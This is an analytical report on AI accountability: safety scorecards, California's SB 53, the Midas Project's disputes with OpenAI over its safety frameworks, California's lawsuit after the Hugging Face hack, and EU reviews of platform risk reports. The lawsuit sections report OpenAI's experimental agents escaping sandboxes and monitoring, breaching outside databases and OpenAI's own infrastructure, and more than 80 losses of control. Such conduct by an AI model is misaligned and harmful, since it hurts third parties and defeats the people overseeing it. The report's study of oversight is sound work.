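The statement is much harder to check or act on than a scorecard. It does not compare Anthropic with other companies, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would have received the same verdict. It also sets no standard that Anthropic could meet to have the verdict withdrawn. An attorney general would still have to work out which duty, if any, the company had breached.

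But an average, unlike a plain verdict, lets a good grade in one area offset a bad grade in another. In the Index, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety, although being open about a danger does not reduce it. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI would outweigh everything else has good reason to reject such an average. The signatories also included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. On Bawn's account of credibility, agreement between people with such different preferences should be more informative to a regulator than agreement within one camp, though some may have had their own reasons for signing.

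### From recommendation to rule

The Index's recommendations to companies are fairly specific. Its reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group and to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. They want Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit, and Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and put numbers on its thresholds. They also want Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has a safety framework, to publish one.

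The advice to lawmakers is more general. The panel called for external verification, a minimum standard of practice, and rigorous enforcement of existing laws, including the AI Act and the independent audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies disclose more about several subjects, and suggest that governments consider intervening. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects.

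The clearest claim that a scorecard's contents became law comes from the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 edition "was incorporated into" the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and into a bill introduced in the US Congress. The AI Act is the more important example because a bill creates no duties unless Congress passes it.

The index could have influenced the Act, since the first edition appeared in October 2023 and the EU passed the Act in 2024. Annex XI of the Act requires developers to document their training compute, training time and energy use, all of which the index covers. But the European Parliament had already asked for computing power and training time in its negotiating position of June 2023, four months before the first edition. The Act does not cite the index, and these are obvious things to ask about a large model. Legislators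 may well have used the index, but the only evidence for this is a claim by the people who produced it.

The case for SaferAI's influence is weaker. Stelling and colleagues observe that their criteria resemble some provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, but the two share a general theme rather than an unusual detail, and both may draw on established risk management. In California, the legislature credited the governor's working group, not a scorecard, in its findings in SB 53.

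The AI Safety Index's conclusion describes the Illinois and EU laws as levers for accountability but does not claim credit for either. The Index itself draws on regulation. It counts signing the EU's Code as an indicator, and its reviewers' evidence sheets listed relevant provisions of the Code, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as background. No statute, code or authority has demonstrably adopted any of the Index's indicators. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and took their growing participation as a sign that they care. However, five companies answered for the July 2026 edition, the same number that *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported for the previous edition.

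A scorecard could still affect enforcement without anyone adopting its indicators. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53. They quote and score each commitment, which in effect identifies the ones specific enough for a company to violate, and a prosecutor could use that work without citing the scores.

Even if Anthropic followed the recommendation to restore pause pledges, its legal duties might not change. Anthropic made its pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If California treats only the Frontier Compliance Framework as the framework that SB 53 requires, the pledge would have to appear there to be enforceable.

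### How far to trust the grades

Critics can fairly object that reading a company's documents is not the same as testing its models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. As an example of the danger, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

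The Index's domain on current harms does include test results, from four sets of safety benchmarks, as well as reported incidents. xAI failed that domain largely because people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images, including of minors. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a project that directly tests and compares how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents. But testing a model cannot show whether anyone at the company has the authority to stop its release. Published documents are also worth grading in their own right where the law makes them binding.

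Personal judgement is a more serious problem for the Index than for its rivals, because its reviewers chose their own weights and readers cannot see how far they disagreed. The Transparency Index had two people score each item independently, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. SaferAI's researchers also used judgement, but readers can look up the reason for each score. The Index's defenders could reply that expert discretion avoids a weakness of fixed formulas, which may give full marks to a useless policy. SaferAI's method has this weakness. For example, it checks whether a framework commits to outside auditing, but not whether the auditors are competent. It is also reassuring that the methods broadly agree. The Index and SaferAI both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and xAI and Mistral are near the bottom of both the Index and the Transparency Index.

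All three scorecards reward companies for disclosure, which may have little to do with safety, so a careful company that discloses little could score worse than a reckless one that discloses more. The Future of Life Institute counts answering its survey as one of its 37 indicators. In the Transparency Index, companies raised their scores by almost ten points on average after seeing their provisional results, mostly by clarifying or updating what they had disclosed.

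Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly, so a poor score means outsiders have no good grounds for confidence. Marking companies down for vague promises also counters the incentive to be vague that SB 53 creates. Under that law, a company that writes "we will pause" risks a penalty if it does not, but it risks almost nothing if it writes "we may consider pausing" instead.

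The Future of Life Institute also has a political agenda. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. One indicator in its scorecard is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Another covers companies' positions on AI safety laws. Axios noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation.

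This could affect which subjects the Index covers and how strictly the reviewers grade, but there is less reason to think it determines the ranking. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. Agreeing with the institute also doesn't seem to improve a company's grades much. The chief executive of Z.ai signed the superintelligence statement, yet Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the domain that includes the endorsement, and an F for existential safety. The other scorecards also disclose possible conflicts. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ratings, and one of the Transparency Index's researchers left for a job at Google after the team had finalised its scores.

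Mistral objected to the Index on other grounds, telling Axios that it penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safety controls. Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by further training. A developer has little control over this once it releases a model's weights. But in the tracker that Whitehead describes, open-weight models fared worst when judged on their behaviour. Mistral also promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework, which it can do while releasing open models.

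## Checking companies against their own safety rules in California

California's SB 53 lets a watchdog go beyond grading a company. It can compare a promise in the company's published safety framework with what the company did, and argue that any gap is illegal. The Midas Project made this kind of argument against OpenAI twice in 2026. Other nonprofits used an older method, petitioning California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI's duties as a charity. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the suit was over a hack.

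### How a company's own rules become binding

SB 53 requires each large developer to follow its own framework, but does not set a level of safety that AI models must reach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

The law imposes several other duties, including reports that the law firm O'Melveny describes in its guide to the statute. Outsiders can check some of these duties much more easily than others.

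| Duty of a large developer | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The text, and any conduct the company describes in public |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment | Whether the report exists and what it covers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Little, until the facts come out some other way |
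| Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Almost nothing, because public-records law exempts the reports |
| Regularly send the same office an assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Almost nothing, for the same reason |

The ban on misleading statements does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It would therefore be hard to punish OpenAI for saying it is "confident" in its compliance, even if a court later disagreed.

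Employees can report some of what outsiders cannot see. The California Legislature barred developers from retaliating against certain employees who take concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and from using contracts or company policies to stop them from doing so.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes as stronger than California's. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Like SB 53, it leaves outside audits voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. An auditor can ask for internal records, whereas the Midas Project could work only from what OpenAI chose to publish.

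### February: a coding model and a missing safeguard

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. According to the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious cyberattacks. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule this out and applied the rating as a precaution.

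The Midas Project argued that the rating triggered a further set of protections, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. These protections deal with misalignment, where a model does something its developer did not intend, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. They are separate from safeguards against people misusing a model.

OpenAI told Nolan that the watchdog had misread the rule, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs the extra protections only if it has high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long stretches. OpenAI's tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

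The wording comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has a table listing the risks that a High-rated cyber model poses in one column and the safeguards it needs in another. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where OpenAI explained that a model with both cyber ability and autonomy might get around sandboxing and monitoring, and so undermine the company's controls on every other risk.

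OpenAI is therefore treating a condition in one column as if it also applied to the next. This has some logic, because if the protections exist only to deal with that risk, a model that can't pose it doesn't need them. OpenAI also wrote that it selects safeguards by first identifying plausible ways the harm could happen.

A second table is harder for OpenAI to explain. Its entry on long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any category that OpenAI tracks. The company was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in two, cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI could answer that the entry applies only to models capable of long-range autonomy, or that the column is headed only "Potential response". But another entry in the same table, on models that undermine safeguards, refers to "the discovered capability". The drafters made that response depend on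 first finding the ability, but they did not do so for autonomy.

OpenAI's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model include showing that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that evidence of limited autonomy belonged in a safeguards report and was not a reason to skip one. OpenAI could perhaps have satisfied its own rule just by setting out that evidence, its limitations and the remaining risk.

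OpenAI's evidence on long-range autonomy was not very strong, since it relied on proxy tests and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy also covers a model that can carry out a cyberattack without human direction, and OpenAI concedes in the system card that GPT-5.3-Codex might be able to automate cyber operations from end to end. OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking ability as a reason for caution, but did not do the same for autonomy.

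The Midas Project's case also has a gap, because the safeguards column covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, not public release. A prosecutor relying on that column would have to prove how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model. The requirement for a safeguards report is not limited to large-scale internal use.

On balance, the text supports the Midas Project, at least on the report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if they were, OpenAI wrote them, and courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, though no court has decided whether to treat an SB 53 framework the same way.

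The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release, but OpenAI put its clarification in the system card. Because SB 53 allows companies 30 days to publish a changed framework, watchdogs and others outside the company can't be sure on the day a model comes out that the published rules are still current.

### September: models without risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under California law. It sorts risks into categories and defines tiers of severity, with Tier 3 the highest. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since May: GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. If a court agreed and treated each release as a single violation, OpenAI could pay at most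 $3 million, or $1 million per release.

OpenAI replied that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company had published ratings under that framework for GPT-5.6 and Astra, including a "critical" cyber rating for Astra.

This answers more for some categories than for others. OpenAI reused much of the language of its old ratings in the new tiers, so a reader can often work out one from the other.

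| Category | Tiers in the new framework | Can a reader infer the tier from the older ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Yes. Tier 2 closely follows High, and Tier 3 closely follows Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Mostly, for biological and chemical risks |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls largely "exploratory" | No. Only the part on AI self-improvement has a close counterpart |
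| Harmful manipulation | None | There is no tier to infer |

The last row conflicts with the allegation as Forlini reported it, that OpenAI had committed to a tier in all four categories. OpenAI defined no tiers for harmful manipulation and explained that it was still developing an approach, so not publishing a tier for that category is very unlikely to have broken the law.

OpenAI also did not explicitly promise to publish tiers for the other three categories. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches. A company could publish such details without naming a tier. OpenAI was firmer about how it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, writing that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". That commits the company to considering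 the tiers internally, but outsiders cannot know whether it did.

The missing assessment of loss of control is more serious than the missing numbers. According to Forlini, the system cards had no section for any of the four categories, and the Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. SB 53 requires a summary of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessment with each new frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed that risk and left it out of the summary, it may have breached the statute directly, regardless of the hedges in its framework. If it never assessed the risk, it did not make the estimate it had committed to making of the severity and probability of loss of control.

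OpenAI could reasonably argue that its evaluations of self-improvement and misaligned behaviour cover the same ground under other names, but its public reply did not make that argument. The reply also fits poorly with OpenAI's designation of the newer document as the one that counts in California.

The September allegation is strong on loss of control, mostly about a formality on cyber and weapons risks, and wrong on manipulation. A prosecutor would probably do better to start from the law's reporting requirement than from the missing tiers.

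The new framework may also have made a repeat of the February dispute harder to win. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes "beyond current legal requirements". If a court accepts that only the newer document is the SB 53 framework, the company's promise of a misalignment safeguards report would no longer be enforceable as part of that framework.

### Petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

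Bonta has separate authority over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit and California's attorney general supervises charities. When the company set out to change its structure and attract more investment, it needed him and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to object.

Several nonprofits asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to object to OpenAI's restructuring. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, urged them to reject a plan giving OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit business. It argued that OpenAI as a whole had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that the Midas Project received a subpoena from OpenAI after raising concerns in an open letter. Other campaigners,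 including former OpenAI employees, wanted the nonprofit to stay in control and its mission to come before investors' returns.

The petitioners lost on the main question when the attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, subject to conditions that OpenAI accepted in an agreement with California. Some of those conditions resemble what campaigners had asked for. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

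There is unusually good evidence that outsiders helped preserve nonprofit control of OpenAI. In May 2025, after campaigners had demanded it, OpenAI abandoned a plan to end that control. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for sharing credit, and the attorneys general had far more power over the outcome than the campaigners did.

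The agreement also lets a committee of the foundation halt the release of a model and commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers. These terms have a more obvious source. In September 2025, after the deaths of young people who had used ChatGPT, the two attorneys general had written to OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex. The nonprofits had helped make the charitable mission an active legal issue, but the deaths better explain why officials began to insist on product safety.

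OpenAI cannot rewrite an agreement with the state on its own, which gives the agreement a clear advantage over a safety framework. But outsiders still have to persuade the attorney general to enforce it. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had campaigned on the restructuring, later asked Bonta to revisit the deal and check whether the foundation was keeping its commitments. In a statement from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, argued that new evidence from a lawsuit and OpenAI's planned stock-market listing made a review urgent.

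### From the Hugging Face hack to a lawsuit

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents had accessed five customer datasets but no customer-facing models or applications. OpenAI told the state that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

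Other authorities responded first. In early August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe, and that it protect employees who reported wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The European Commission also questioned the company about its incidents.

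California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena and, on 16 November, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco. The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. It lists similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, discovered later, on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. In another incident, experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

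Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI deceived the public. He argues that the company assured people it tested its models under strict control, while it deliberately removed protections from experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI had also publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators. According to the complaint, the company "continues to stonewall" and has answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

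OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards.

The complaint relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53, and the opening paragraphs do not mention any watchdog. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

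California's choice of laws lets it seek more than the civil penalties that SB 53's enforcement clause provides. The state is also asking for the return of money, the surrender of profits and, above all, court orders that would change how OpenAI operates. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum penalty under that law. But a misleading claim can reach many customers, and a court might count violations by the number of customers reached.

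SB 53 is also hard to apply to the hack. A state official had already told legislators that it fell short of the law's reporting threshold. A prosecutor could have argued that OpenAI broke its duty to follow its own framework, which says that it runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. But that line appears in a list of protections against insider threats, and OpenAI could reply that it did have a sandbox but the sandbox failed. Much of the framework also covers only models that the company has released, with a narrower provision for some it uses internally.

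OpenAI has asked the legislature to close part of this gap. In August, it proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents, The Next Web reported. Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI in February, welcomed the request. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks 18 days earlier. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, so it would not cover a company that breaks its own safety framework without anyone getting hacked.

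### What prompted the state to act

The order of events in 2026 is mostly clear.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Fortune reports the Midas Project's first allegation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the hack |
| August or September | Bonta announces a formal investigation |
| 14 September | Fortune reports the second allegation |
| 30 September | The state serves its subpoena |
| 16 November | The state sues |

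The start date of the investigation is uncertain. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) dates the announcement to "last month", but the office posted it late on 30 September and updated it on 1 October, so the phrase could mean August or September. Xinhua takes it to mean September. If that is correct, the second allegation could have come shortly before or shortly after the announcement.

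The state's notice describes a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) likewise reported that the investigation began after the attack. The February allegation had been public for more than five months before the hack without leading to any visible action. Bonta's office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly, so there could be an SB 53 inquiry that has not been announced.

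The state's demands also differ from the watchdog's. The Midas Project wanted OpenAI to apply specific safeguards and assess its models as promised. The state wants OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors experimental models, and it wants money repaid.

The evidence therefore suggests that the incident led to the lawsuit. The incident would have given Bonta ample reason to sue even if the Midas Project had never existed. The petitions over the restructuring are an equally unlikely cause, although they concerned one of the defendants. The complaint's opening relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law, not on the foundation's duties as a charity.

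The clause that the Midas Project cited in its February complaint, however, described OpenAI's concern that a model able to hack and act alone might get past sandboxing and monitoring. Agents running on different, experimental models did roughly that in July. This suggests that reading a company's rules closely can draw attention to a real danger months before anything goes wrong, and that California had no procedure requiring anyone in government to respond. It doesn't prove that the missing report would have prevented the hack.

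### Checking promises that mean very little

A watchdog without access to a company can examine only public documents. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), explains why California should go further. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise. In return, they must disclose evidence that public bodies can use to verify their claims. The report treats this evidence as part of the law's value, because lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed.

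Verification is the less developed half of this arrangement. Ziosi et al. conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The OpenAI case supports both points. An independent assessor with access could have established whether OpenAI reviewed the loss-of-control tiers for Astra, which readers cannot determine from system cards. The state obtained its figure of more than 80 incidents only after it had opened an investigation.

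The Carnegie paper traces the "trust but verify" approach to the report of the governor's working group, which co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead. He has since joined Anthropic, another contributor now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't make the paper's argument wrong, but they show how few experts could serve as independent assessors.

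A more basic objection is that verification cannot make up for a promise with little content. Johnston described SB 53's minimum standard as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Even with verification, companies would have an incentive to be vague, which SaferAI tries to counter with its ratings.

OpenAI's two documents show how much wording matters. The older one, written before SB 53 existed, includes an instruction to "require" safeguards against misalignment, and the Midas Project could build a case on it. In the newer one, written with the law in mind, OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" seek advice from outside experts. Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty, because the newer framework covers risks such as manipulation that nobody yet knows how to measure well. The framework also had to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice,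 so the more cautious drafting may not be due only to legal liability.

SB 53 does limit how empty a framework can be by requiring developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they decide on safeguards. The law doesn't specify how precise those descriptions must be, and the Carnegie paper lists the right level of detail among the choices California still has to make. Illinois will face the same difficulty with its audits if auditors measure companies mainly against the companies' own frameworks. An auditor deciding whether OpenAI used risk tiers wherever it was "practicable" would have little to go on except OpenAI's opinion of what was practicable.

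## Reviews of platforms' own risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The largest online platforms in Europe also write their own risk documents, but they have less say over what counts as compliance than AI developers do under SB 53. The DSA lists the risks a platform must assess and requires its countermeasures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The European Commission can therefore act against a company for a poor assessment, even if the company has kept all its promises. According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body of national regulators, the Commission first did so in May 2026, when it found that the shopping platform Temu had not diligently assessed the risk of illegal products on its site.

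### The yearly cycle

Each year, a very large platform or search engine goes through four steps.

| Step | What the company does | Where outsiders come in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Assesses risks from the design, functioning and use of its service every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks | The company should involve experts, affected groups and civil society "where appropriate" |
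| Mitigation (Article 35) | Takes measures against the risks it has identified | The same consultation applies |
| Audit (Article 37) | Pays an independent auditor to check its compliance, then reports within a month on its response | Civil society has little role, and most companies have hired one of the four biggest accounting firms |
| Publication (Article 42) | Publishes the assessment, the measures and the audit | Anyone can review them |

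Only the Commission can enforce these duties, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Watchdogs often read an edited account of how a platform worked more than a year earlier. Companies carried out their first assessments in 2023 but published them in November 2024, because Article 42 lets them wait until three months after they receive the audit. Before publishing, they may also remove confidential information and details that could make the service less secure.

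The consultation duty is weak because it appears only in recital 90, part of the explanatory text before the DSA's articles. Researchers have firmer rights under Article 40. If they are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks, they can collect a platform's public data. Since October 2025, those who meet stricter conditions have also been able to apply for non-public data through national regulators. Other groups can complain to a regulator, send evidence to the Board for its annual report on systemic risks, or go to court.

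In *Who speaks and who is heard?*, Correia de Carvalho and Griffin (2026) used a 14-person focus group and 21 interviews to ask activists, researchers, journalists and others which of these routes worked. Participants thought lobbying the companies was the least useful, and many considered litigation among the most promising. Groups without research budgets or contacts in Brussels found it harder to be heard, which supports the concern that well-organised complainants set a regulator's agenda.

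### What reviewers found in the reports

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covers six services run by Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The group, a network of nongovernmental organisations, compared the reports with the DSA, with one another, and with independent research and leaked documents.

Its main criticism was that companies concentrated on what users post and neglected the effects of their own platforms' design. Only Google explicitly considered whether its features might stimulate addiction in children. Facebook's 95-page report used the phrase "problematic use" just once. X acknowledged that heavy use of social media might increase the risk of depression and suicidal thoughts, but the countermeasure it listed was a ban on users promoting suicide, which does not reduce heavy use.

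The group also found that readers could not check whether the countermeasures worked. For example, TikTok listed tools for managing screen time, although its internal documents reportedly showed that the tools had little effect on how long teenagers spent on the app. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) found the same conflict when it compared TikTok's report with documents released in US litigation. The group also cited a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Ireland watching a YouTube video about eating disorders. A third of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful eating-disorder content. YouTube's panels directing users to crisis support appeared in only two of the 27 EU countries.

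Companies replied that publishing more data could expose trade secrets or help bad actors, and that the DSA does not explicitly require it. The group answered the first objection well, suggesting that a platform could publish roughly how much weight its recommender system gives each signal, for instance by quartile, and give the exact numbers only to auditors. Its legal argument was weaker because it relied mainly on the DSA's general aim of building trust. Article 35 provides a better argument, since a company can hardly show that a measure is "effective" without evidence of its effects, although it could show that evidence to the Commission privately.

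Unlike a developer's framework under SB 53, a risk report also does not bind a company to the measures it lists. X had listed its blocking feature as a protection against gender-based violence, then changed it in 2024 so that blocked accounts could still see a user's public posts. The group wanted the Commission to investigate. Dropping a listed measure is not a breach in itself, so the Commission would have to show that X's remaining measures were inadequate.

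The next round of reports was little better, according to *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy. The two groups read the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025, looking at risks to elections and public debate, and rated each company on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". Meta, Google and LinkedIn never scored above the midpoint, "limited".

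| | Meta | Google | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines risks from its own design | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| Takes a broad view of public debate | Weak | Limited | Weak |
| Lets readers assess whether measures work | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| Explains who did the work and what consultation changed | Weak | Limited | Limited |

Companies consulted outside groups, or at least listed meetings with them, but Liberties and EPD found "no traceable evidence that stakeholder input altered mitigation design". *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), covers five platforms' reports from 2023 to 2025 and calls on companies to explain what feedback they received and how they used it.

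These reviews assess only what companies published, and companies may know more than they write down. Lawfare describes the reports as defensive documents and argues that reviewers should distinguish the work the DSA requires from work companies do voluntarily. Requiring companies to publish every candid internal finding would reveal more, but it would also give them a reason to stop looking for problems.

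At least one of the reviewers' criticisms has reappeared in an enforcement case. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta "did not adequately assess the risks of its addictive design". The Coordination Group had published much the same criticism 16 months earlier. But the Commission had opened proceedings against Meta over addictive design in May 2024, before Meta's report or the group's review came out, so the review could have added to the case but not started it.

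### What the European Board did with the evidence

Article 35(2) requires the Board, working with the Commission, to report each year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. The Board published its first report in November 2025, drawing on companies' reports, audits and outside research. Eurochild, a children's rights network, says the Board included its insights in the report. Liberties and EPD argue that the report still explained the risks as the companies do, attributing harm to bad actors and treating platform design as largely neutral.

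According to an annex to the Board's second report, of July 2026, 33 bodies sent evidence in March 2026, and the Board also considered 47 other publications, including the reviews by ECNL and by Liberties and EPD. Not all of this material came from civil society in the usual sense. The contributors include a news agency and a Belgian public body, and the accounting firm KPMG produced two of the publications.

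The Board also says it will accept a risk that companies left out of their reports when several independent experts from research institutions and civil society corroborate it. This is a sensible safeguard against false alarms, but it makes it hard for a small group on its own to get a new problem recognised.

The civil-society reviews barely covered generative AI. It was not among the four themes in the Coordination Group's review or Liberties and EPD's four benchmarks. The Board covered it more, listing AI as something that can aggravate risks to minors and citing sexual deepfakes and concerns about the effects of chatbots on mental well-being. In the Board's discussion of illegal products and activities, online marketplaces reported that AI could produce realistic fake reviews at scale, while civil-society groups raised the more serious harms of extortion and photos altered to make people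 appear naked. Still, only three of the 47 publications mention AI in their titles.

Including a risk in the Board's report creates no new duty. The Board wrote that nothing in the report should be read as guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35, so inclusion does not set a regulatory expectation either. Article 35(2) calls for best practices, but the Board declined to describe any company's practice as "best" or even "good". Liberties and EPD feared that companies would take this caution as a sign of patience. The reports could still matter in a future case. Article 34 covers foreseeable harm, and a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a risk the Board had described two years in a row.

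### Researchers' complaints and the fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: X sold "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, kept an inadequate archive of its advertisements, and failed to give researchers effective access to public data.

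X's failure to give researchers access to data accounted for €40 million of the fine. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's evidence, using a redacted copy of the decision released by a US congressional committee. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the applications part-time, and X's terms of service banned scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 or more a month.

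The evidence that outsiders influenced this decision is strong. Researchers had complained publicly about X for years. The Commission drew on interviews and exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts, and cited many of their complaints. The changes it ordered also match what researchers wanted. X must give them free access, stop rejecting people because they work outside the EU or aren't affiliated with an institution, and drop its ban on scraping by those who qualify.

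The researchers helped establish that X had breached a duty already in Article 40, though the Commission also had X's internal documents. This was an easy case for what McCubbins and Schwartz call "fire alarm" oversight, because researchers know at once when X rejects their applications.

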